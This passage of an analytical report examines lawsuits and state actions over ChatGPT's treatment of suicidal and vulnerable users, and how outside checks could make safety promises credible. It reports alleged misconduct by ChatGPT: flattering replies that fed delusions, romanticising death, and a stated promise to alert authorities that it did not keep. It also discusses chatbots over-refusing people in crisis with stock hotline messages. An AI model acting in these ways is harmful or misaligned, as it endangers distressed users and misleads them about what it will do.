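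Cases that predate the 2025 promises can still test older claims. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son such information. If the transcripts support this allegation, that safeguard failed.

Alice Carrier's case shows why the model a person used matters as well as the date. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) identifies her model as GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought that model back for paying customers in August 2025, so a user could be harmed by it that autumn without ever using the updated default model. OpenAI responded that the version she used is no longer available and that it has kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged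 daughter's suicide* (2026). Her death may therefore reveal little about today's ChatGPT, but OpenAI's response isn't evidence that today's ChatGPT is safe.

Alice's mother also alleges that Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. That may turn out to be negligent, but it probably didn't break a promise, because the human review OpenAI described in August 2025 was for threats to other people. OpenAI didn't announce a similar review for suicidal adults until May 2026, with Trusted Contact.

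The Tumbler Ridge shooting came well after the autumn changes. Families of the victims have filed seven federal suits accusing OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter, according to Michigan Public (2026). But OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to call the police, two months before it published its policy on police referrals. When a promise concerns a company's process, the date of its decision matters more than the date of the harm. The shooter had also returned after being banned, but OpenAI promised better detection of such users only after the attack.

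A woman with epilepsy died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This could be a serious failure, but OpenAI's promises about detecting emotional distress don't cover it.

### The death of Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib's case is the only one in the table that clearly tests the autumn 2025 changes. He lived in Lebanon and had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he hadn't asked about. His father told KQED that he counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

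In late March 2026, Mathias told ChatGPT he was having suicidal thoughts. His family alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and later agreed to help him schedule posts for after his death, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has said of the California cases in general that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

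By then, OpenAI had updated its default model, introduced age prediction and promised to train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with teenagers. If the transcripts match what the family says, OpenAI's protections failed badly at least once. To work out which promise failed, a court would need to know which model replied, whether OpenAI had classified him as a minor and whether his account was linked to a parent's.

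The family also objects that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation or alert the emergency services. OpenAI hadn't promised to end such conversations. Whether it had promised to alert the authorities depends on whether Altman's September 2025 pledge still counted after OpenAI used more cautious wording later. The case provides no evidence about Trusted Contact or ChatGPT for Teens, because both launched after Mathias died.

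Tech Justice Law announced his family's suit in October, along with suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill wanted to use ChatGPT to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted it as an authoritative source of information. Their lawyers say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left both with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The dates of their conversations would show whether their cases also belong with Mathias's.

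### The dispute over causation

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT's referrals, and the company's usage policies. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, those policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI called Adam's use "misuse". The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

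Lines was diagnosed in 2024, and in February 2025 a manic episode led to an altercation on a plane. His lawyers don't deny that he was already ill, but they argue that ChatGPT made the illness more dangerous. He had told it about his diagnosis and medication, yet when he worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", it allegedly replied that doubt was part of the journey. So (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* that Matthew Bergman, one of Lines's lawyers, accuses OpenAI of using the disclosure to draw him in deeper.

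Both sides could be partly right, because an illness can begin without a chatbot and still get worse because of one. The lawyers in Mathias's case say instead that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes ChatGPT's influence more plausible, but it isn't conclusive, because people can hide suicidal thoughts. Rottenberg had a therapist but told only a chatbot about hers.

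A chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and even good statistics might not settle an individual case. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy use of a flattering chatbot made people 1.5 times as likely to die by suicide. In a group where 100 people would otherwise have died, 150 would die, but the statistics couldn't identify which 50 deaths the chatbot had caused.

Judging whether a company kept a safety promise often doesn't require proving that its chatbot caused harm. If a company promises to direct suicidal users to help and its chatbot doesn't do so, the company has broken its promise even if the user recovers. A user's prior illness is a weak defence here, because crisis safeguards exist for people who are already vulnerable. The argument about misuse is weaker still, because a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm won't stop suicidal people from talking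 to it. That argument may help OpenAI in court, but it doesn't show that a safeguard worked.

The crisis-line referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but counting them isn't enough. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. It also suggested hotlines to Carrier, but according to her mother's suit, when Carrier replied that they didn't help, ChatGPT agreed with her. A count of referrals would include that suggestion and miss the reply that undermined it.

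### Why the number of cases is not a rate

The coordinated California proceeding grew from 12 cases in February 2026 to 18 in June and 33 by December. That growth doesn't show a matching rise in the danger from ChatGPT over those months, because lawsuits can come long after the harm. Lines sued about 15 months after his suicide attempt. PPC Land (2026) reported that Sam Nelson's parents sued nearly a year after his death, alleging that GPT-4o had given him dangerous advice about combining drugs. Many of the suits filed in 2026 are therefore about ChatGPT as it was in 2025.

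Publicity also leads families to search old chats and contact lawyers, and a few organisations bring many of the cases. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before filing four more in October. OpenAI reported in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers were planning more suits, so some of the growth in cases was predictable.

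The small total isn't reassuring either, because some families never find the chats and others, like Rottenberg's, decide not to sue. The number of deaths among users would also be misleading on its own. At the world's suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 people in a population of one billion would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have used a chatbot shortly before they died.

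Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the comparable opportunities for failure. Suppose OpenAI finds 60 dangerous replies in one million conversations with suicidal users before a change, and 90 in three million afterwards. The number of dangerous replies has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 60 to 30 per million conversations. A legal duty to report incidents would make the count of dangerous replies more complete, but it wouldn't supply the number of conversations with suicidal users.

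OpenAI could test whether a safeguard works by giving it to some randomly chosen users before the rest and measuring both groups in the same way. This would give good evidence of how it affects ChatGPT's replies. Finding out whether fewer people came to harm would also require consent and follow-up outside the app. The study would have to be very large, because deaths are rare even in a high-risk group.

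### What the courts have revealed and what remains sealed

Lawsuits can force out evidence through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant records. So far, though, much of the new detail has come from chats that users or their families already had. Soelberg had posted some of his conversations on social media. Fortune (2025) reported that his mother's heirs sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and directed it at her.

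In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI's published figures couldn't have revealed this because they are totals and averages. If the number is right, OpenAI could detect the danger, and its failure was in how it responded.

OpenAI's internal records could confirm or disprove such claims, and courts can order the company to produce them. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleged that GPT-4o had fed the delusions of a man accused of stalking. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over the man's chat logs. The logs went to the woman's lawyers but were not made public.

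OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the Raine family wanted only part of the transcripts kept under seal. The company said it would follow the court's decision on what to release. There are good reasons to protect some of this material, including the privacy of the dead and of the people they wrote about. But while the transcripts stay sealed, outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that the full history shows ChatGPT didn't cause Adam Raine's death.

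The California proceeding could eventually answer some of these questions, but it has moved slowly. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought the first 12 cases together on 3 February. OpenAI supported combining them, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, were opposed. The order paused every case, including the Raines', and barred new discovery motions until a judge took charge of the group.

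In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

As of December, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win some claims by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If that is right, those claims would fail, but the negligence claims might still succeed.

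Some evidence may emerge sooner in other courts. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge has let the suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead separately, finding that the law allowed but didn't require him to pause it for the California cases. The Tumbler Ridge families' suits are also in federal court.

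## Can the law turn a voluntary promise into an obligation?

US states can punish a company for a safety promise that misled people, and ten are now trying to do so with OpenAI. But this doesn't necessarily make the company keep its promise, because it can sometimes comply with a ruling on deception by changing its public statements and leaving its chatbot as it was. Governments that want particular safeguards need a statute, a settlement or a broader court order, though two early state laws on companion chatbots require fairly little.

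### What a state has to prove

A deception claim accuses a company of misleading consumers about its product. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that consumer's detriment. To collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must also show that the company acted wilfully. For this, it is enough that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

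The state has to show that the company made a public safety promise and that its product didn't match it. The promise is easier to show, because it is dated and in the company's own words. Florida's lawyers write that they have personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements. They allege everything else "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but still have to prove it.

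Suppose a company advertises that it alerts parents within an hour, but half the alerts in its records took more than a day. A state could argue that parents let their children use the chatbot because of that claim. The state wouldn't have to prove that a late alert led to a child's injury.

Florida has also brought product-liability claims, which, unlike its deception claims, require it to show that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the defect caused harm. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A company can lose such a case even if it made no promises. Deception claims also avoid the dispute in the California families' cases over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because Florida's consumer law covers both.

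The wording of a promise also matters in court. American judges usually hold that no reasonable buyer relies on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" may be puffery, but a claim about how alerts work probably wouldn't be. Plans are also harder to challenge than descriptions of an existing product, because a company can sincerely intend to build something and then fail to.

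### New Mexico's case against Meta

The states suing OpenAI can model their cases on New Mexico's recent win against Meta. New Mexico sued in 2023, and in March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. PBS reported that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful content.

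The New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations in the case against Meta and set the penalty at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million (Agraz, 2026, *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). The method of counting can matter more than the penalty for each violation. A misleading sentence on a website could count as one violation or, if a million people in the state read it, as a million. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, 37,500 violations would reach the New Mexico total.

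A judge then ruled on the state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. In August he ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million programme to address the youth mental health crisis, as Lopez (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory'*, bringing the two awards to $942 million. But the $567 million was awarded for the nuisance, not as a penalty for deception, so New Mexico's case doesn't show that a false safety claim alone can lead to such an award.

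The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the crisis, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He ordered Meta to keep improving its age checks and to try, within two years, to build a model that better identifies children under 13. He didn't order changes to Meta's algorithms, because such changes might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech and with Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post.

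Meta said it would appeal both decisions, and neither binds courts in other states. Most of the harmful material on Facebook and Instagram comes from other users, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, so Section 230 may protect OpenAI less than it protects Meta.

Meta later agreed to settle other states' child-safety claims for up to $18 billion. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) links that settlement to the states' new interest in AI.

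### The government cases against OpenAI

| Government | Date | Action | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Lawsuit | False safety claims, unfair practices, defective design and public nuisance |
| Alabama | August 2026 | Subpoena | Possible deceptive trade practices |
| British Columbia | September 2026 | Lawsuit | Failure to notify the authorities before the Tumbler Ridge shooting |
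| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | Eight separate lawsuits | False safety claims, harm to children and use of their data |
| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | Lawsuit | Endangering children and misleading parents |
| 42 states, led by New York | Under way by October 2026 | Investigation | Product safety and privacy |

British Columbia's case depends more on what OpenAI should have told the police than on what it told consumers. OpenAI had said only that it "may" refer imminent threats, so the province probably can't win just by showing that the company broke a promise.

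The eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but each is before a different state court under that state's law. Including the Florida and Oregon suits, ten courts could soon be considering similar claims, and they may disagree. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer, describes New Mexico's case as the template for the eight suits. According to the article, the outcome will probably depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product.

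Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses OpenAI of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The state is asking for at least $2.035 billion and, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), stronger safeguards.

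### Which statements the states call false

| What OpenAI said or implied | Who disputes it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | Tests by researchers posing as teenagers; Adam Raine's death; parental controls that families don't have to use |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Former employees' accounts of a rush to release products |
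| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | Florida | A one-week evaluation of GPT-4o |
| ChatGPT is reliable | Florida and the eight states | Errors in legal, medical and tax answers |
| The app suits users aged 12 or 13 and over | The eight states | Reports of harm to minors |
| OpenAI would devote more computing power to safety research | The eight states | OpenAI's alleged failure to do so |

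The claim about teenagers matters most for mental health. Florida opens its complaint with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls and responds "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

Some of Florida's evidence is too old to show that a statement still on OpenAI's LinkedIn page in June 2026 was false at that time. Adam Raine died before OpenAI introduced parental controls, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its tests the month before the controls came out. His death and the tests show that ChatGPT was unsafe for some teenagers in 2025.

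Some of Florida's evidence is about other products, but a court deciding whether OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT will want evidence about ChatGPT. The state cites a Drexel University study to show that teenagers become dependent on AI "such as ChatGPT", but the study's title refers to companion chatbots. Florida also cites a Common Sense Media survey of AI companions.

Florida's argument is stronger when it compares the slogan with the small print. "By default" suggests that protection is automatic, but parents get alerts only if they link their account to their teenager's, and even then only in "limited situations". The state overstates its case when it alleges that the free version has no age checks "whatsoever", because OpenAI had introduced age prediction in January.

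The Youth AI Safety Institute's October results would help a state more than most of the research in Florida's complaint, because they concern ChatGPT itself after OpenAI launched its teenage version. If a state used them, the dispute over how long the accounts had been linked would matter in court, and the state could demand the records that would settle it. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Oregon's suit, filed the month after those results, directly targets ChatGPT's protections for children.

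Florida's allegations about testing could be powerful if the state can prove them. It alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to a day before a rival Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also cites press reports quoting an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." But Florida's deception count doesn't quote a statement in which OpenAI promised consumers a certain amount of testing. The closest thing in the complaint is the company's Preparedness Framework, a published policy on testing for catastrophic risks that few parents would have read.

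OpenAI's pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power is a more straightforward example of a voluntary promise that became evidence. The eight states allege that OpenAI broke the pledge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. The states present this as part of a "façade of safety", along with OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status. A judge might still doubt that ordinary users chose ChatGPT because of the pledge.

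Florida makes a more unusual argument that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. If a court accepts that a chatbot's replies can count as a company's statements to consumers, many other replies could be challenged as deceptive. According to Florida, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, that it would alert the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, and then didn't. Florida lists this among the harms but not among the deceptive statements, though it may be the clearest false promise in the complaint.

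Florida also alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio doesn't prove much, because the right answer is often yes. The state also makes the same mistake as Michael Lines's lawyers. It applies OpenAI's apology for the April 2025 update to Adam Raine, who died before the update.

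### How OpenAI is defending itself

In public, OpenAI has mainly pointed to its safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The company also said that no system can be perfect and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It described its protections for young people as "industry-leading", a claim that a state could test.

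Newer safeguards help OpenAI defend its newer statements. They don't show that what it told parents in 2025 was true at the time.

Platformer expects OpenAI to argue, as Meta did, that the Constitution protects ChatGPT's replies as free speech. This defence is weaker against a deception claim than against most others, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. A state can focus on what OpenAI told parents and use the chats only to show that those statements were untrue. The defence is stronger when a state asks a judge to control what ChatGPT may write, as Judge Biedscheid's caution about Meta's algorithms suggests.

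Platformer also expects OpenAI to argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. OpenAI has already made that argument about Adam Raine. It could defeat a negligence claim or reduce the damages, but it doesn't rebut a parent's claim that OpenAI misdescribed the alerts. It could still matter to Florida's nuisance claim, because the state has to connect ChatGPT to harm across the community.

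### What the courts could order

Florida is seeking penalties, damages and an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. OpenAI could comply with that part of the order by deleting a slogan and adding a warning. This would give parents more accurate information without changing how ChatGPT replies to a teenager in crisis. Florida also wants OpenAI to obtain parents' consent before it collects data from children under 13, which would change how the service works.

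On 28 September, Florida asked for a much broader temporary order while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In November, Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, still listed the request as undecided.

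Much of the support for that request has little to do with mental health. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cites AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems. To show that ChatGPT is unsafe for minors, the motion quotes the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate as saying "there are no guardrails". That remark dates from the time of the group's tests, so a judge deciding whether teenagers need urgent protection now should give it little weight.

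The eight states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. If OpenAI lost or settled, it might have to accept specific duties with deadlines. A court can hold a company in contempt for violating an order, but not for breaking a promise in a blog post. A settlement could, for example, require OpenAI to alert parents within an hour, which is now only its aim.

### Laws that require safeguards or reports

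Statutes can set requirements before anyone is hurt, including for companies that have made no promises. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's law on AI companions both cover chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. The table shows their main requirements as first enacted.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
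| Users who mention suicide or self-harm | The company must have a protocol that includes referring them to crisis services | The company must make reasonable efforts to detect this and refer them to crisis services |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled; at least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours after that |
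| What the company must publish | Details of its crisis protocol, on its website | Nothing |
| What it must report to the state | Its protocols and its number of crisis referrals, every year from 1 July 2027, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Nothing |
| Who can enforce the law | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

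These laws may cover even a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because many people use it for companionship. But a company could dispute that its product is covered, particularly if it sells the product mainly as a work tool.

The publication rule may turn out to be the most useful part of California's law. A company must publicly describe its crisis protocol, so it can't avoid scrutiny by saying nothing, and a state can treat an inaccurate description as deceptive. But the law doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak system.

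California's annual reports will also be hard to interpret. A company that made 500,000 referrals one year and 700,000 the next might have improved its detection, gained more users or started sending hotline numbers to people who didn't need them. The reports won't show how many people in danger got no referral. The first reports aren't due until July 2027, so nobody can use them before then to judge what companies did in the law's first year.

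New York's law is easier for a large company to ignore. If the state counts one violation a day, breaking the law for a year would cost at most about $5.5 million, far less than Meta's penalty in New Mexico. But the attorney general doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue.

The federal government has mostly gathered information. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into seven companies uses a power to demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency may learn much about how the companies test their chatbots, but the public will see only what the agency publishes. Such an inquiry doesn't make a promise enforceable, though it can lead to cases that do.

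The letter that attorneys general sent to 13 companies in December 2025 about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies wasn't binding, but it could still matter in a later lawsuit. In a state such as Florida, where penalties depend on what a company should have known, one that has received a written warning will find it harder to plead ignorance.

### Could liability make chatbots less helpful?

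If companies can lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a safety promise, they may promise less. OpenAI has already softened its promise to alert parents. Fear of lawsuits could explain the change, but so could experience with a system that can't catch every case.

OpenAI's cautious wording didn't protect it. Florida quotes "limited situations" as evidence that the broader claim about keeping teenagers safe was misleading. Silence might not have protected the company either, because leaving out a serious risk can also be deceptive. A company is safest making narrow, accurate claims and avoiding slogans that go beyond them, which would also be good for parents.

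A more serious problem is that companies may publish fewer bad results if their admissions are used against them. Florida is using OpenAI's apology for sycophancy against it, along with a 2023 technical report in which the company acknowledged that its model could give advice on committing crimes. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its new models had scored worse on self-harm, a decision its lawyers may question. A legal duty to publish such scores would reduce this problem, since every company would have to disclose the same things.

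Liability could also affect how chatbots treat people in crisis. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some major chatbots protect their makers by refusing to engage. These chatbots readily answer questions about feeling less sad, but respond to more dangerous ones with a refusal or a standard hotline message. A teenager talking about their distress for the first time may feel rejected and be less willing to seek help again.

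One proposal is that chatbots should act more like teachers, religious leaders and others in the community who are trained to notice a crisis. A trained helper asks directly about the danger, stays in the conversation and works out a realistic next step with the person. A chatbot could help someone write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It should also explain that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects.

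Kaveladze and colleagues make an argument without measuring how often chatbots avoid people in crisis or showing that fear of liability is the reason. They also disclose interests in the outcome. Half of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, while writing the paper, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

ChatGPT's recent behaviour only partly fits their theory. After ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, it asked teenagers in crisis fewer questions, as a company trying to limit its liability might want, but it also mentioned hotlines less often. A company concerned only about liability would probably have mentioned them more often, because a hotline number is one of the easiest things to point to in court, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

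Their underlying concern is still strong, because some failures are much easier to bring to court than others. A harmful reply leaves a transcript that a family can take to a lawyer, but a person who gets a cold hotline message, closes the app and gives up seeking help leaves almost no evidence that the chatbot failed them.

Suppose 10,000 people in crisis use each of two chatbots (the figures are invented). The first keeps talking with them, helps 300 find care and gives five a dangerous reply. The second sends only a hotline number, helps 200 find care and gives nobody a dangerous reply. The first may well do more good overall, but only its maker faces possible lawsuits, one for each dangerous reply.

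California's law could add to this imbalance. It requires companies to make referrals and count them, but not to track whether the chatbot kept talking with the user or whether the referral was useful. A company that sent everyone the same hotline message might comply more easily than one that tried to help.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some liability if they can show they follow guidelines on crisis support. This could make companies more willing to let a chatbot keep talking to someone in distress, but it would be risky if the guidelines were weak. Chatbots tend to handle explicit suicide plans better than vague signs of danger, so guidelines that covered only explicit plans could protect a company in the cases where its chatbot most often fails.

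A safe harbour also wouldn't have to cover deception. Lawmakers could protect a company when a careful attempt to help someone goes wrong, and still let states sue if it has misled parents about what its chatbot does.

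## What kind of checking would make a promise credible?

A safety promise is credible if someone independent of the company can examine the evidence and publish the result, and if the company loses something when it breaks the promise. No chatbot company has accepted such checks on its promises to users in distress. Anthropic and OpenAI came closer in October and November 2026, when they agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies, but those agreements cover other dangers.

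Lawsuits can't do the job alone, because much of the proof sits in the company's own records.

### Eight kinds of check

The table compares the main options. The answers are typical ones, and a particular contract or law can change them.

| Check | What the checker can see | Who pays and chooses | Who may publish | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | What the company shows it | The company | Mostly the company | Advice the company can reject |
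| Tests with ordinary accounts | The product as users see it | The tester and its funders | The tester | Bad publicity; evidence for a lawsuit |
| Shared clinical benchmark | Replies to set conversations | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | A low score |
| Anonymised data for researchers | A selection of real chats | The company chooses the data | The researchers, within an agreement | Publicity and more research |
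| Embedded assessors | Internal models, tests and records within an agreed scope | The company chooses; payment varies | The assessors, after redactions | Whatever the company decides |
| Independent audit | The records, systems and staff behind a claim | Usually the company | The auditor | A bad report; more if a contract or law provides for it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Cases that companies must report | Lawmakers set the duty; companies bear the cost | The regulator | Investigation or a penalty |
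| Court-appointed monitor | What the judge orders the company to show | The court chooses; the company often pays | The monitor, through the court | A further court order |

OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The company had said beforehand that the council would advise on its products and research, but that OpenAI would remain accountable for its own choices. Advisers can stop a bad idea before launch, which an auditor who arrives later can't do, and the council's objections reportedly helped stop ChatGPT's adult mode. But OpenAI picks the members and the questions, and the public may never find out if it overrules them.

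Testers with ordinary accounts need nobody's permission, but they can't always explain what they find. In the dispute over parental alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute could report that no alert had arrived, but not why. Such tests are also hard to repeat. Liao and colleagues warn that their own results are a snapshot, because companies update companion apps and the models behind them without public version numbers.

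A shared benchmark such as VERA-MH tests every company's chatbot on the same situations. That matters because inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October. She also said that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman was talking about AI agents, but VERA-MH has the same limitation, so it can't test crisis alerts.

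Anonymised data, like the data Transluce received from OpenAI and Anthropic, can show how real people talk to a chatbot. The company still chooses what to hand over, and researchers can't contact anonymous users to ask what happened next.

Court-appointed monitors can have the most power, but courts usually appoint them after the harm has occurred. The privacy ombudsman in Character.AI's bankruptcy can only advise the judge. A settlement with OpenAI could give a monitor more power, including the right to demand records and to ask the court to enforce a deadline.

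### What medicine safety can and can't teach

A reporting duty would give regulators a steadier supply of cases than lawsuits and news stories do. Drug makers have had one for decades. In the US, a drug maker must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of learning of it. "Serious" includes deaths, hospital stays and lasting disability, and "unexpected" means the drug's label doesn't already warn of the reaction. The company must report even if it doubts its drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can also report reactions directly to the FDA.

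The FDA's analysts then look for patterns. Suppose that 4% of reports about one drug mention hallucinations (40 of 1,000), compared with 1% of reports about similar drugs (100 of 10,000). That difference is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes hallucinations. It also can't show how many patients have them, because many reactions go unreported.

Much of this would work for chatbots. A company could report a death or a psychotic episode without admitting fault, within a fixed time and under a shared definition of "serious". Regulators could then compare ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by the share of each one's reports that mention delusions, which would be useful even without a count of users at risk.

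A drug's ingredients stay the same from month to month, but a chatbot can change overnight and can behave differently after a long conversation. A useful incident report would therefore need the model version, the date and the safeguards that were active. Chatbots also don't go through clinical trials, from which regulators learn what side effects to expect before a drug goes on sale. And a user may tell nobody but the chatbot about a problem, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug may notice the patient's reaction.

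Chatbot companies have one advantage over drug makers because they often hold a word-for-word record of what happened. Enforcing a reporting duty is the harder problem. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but a general chatbot needs no approval, so the duty would need its own penalties.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun working inside the company. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

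Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR, an outside evaluator. It can require redactions in categories it set beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Other evaluators have less access, under a three-tier system described in a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by 春夏冬 (2026). Evaluators in the bottom tier see only what Anthropic selects for a narrow study and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval and can say whether they think the redactions were justified. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and far more access.

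Redactions can still remove much of a review's evidence, and readers can't judge how much from the contract alone. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the evidence behind them was missing. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had been done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic cut nothing from it.

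That reason for secrecy would seldom apply to a promise about distressed users, because a rival can't use the number of parents who got a late alert to train a better model.

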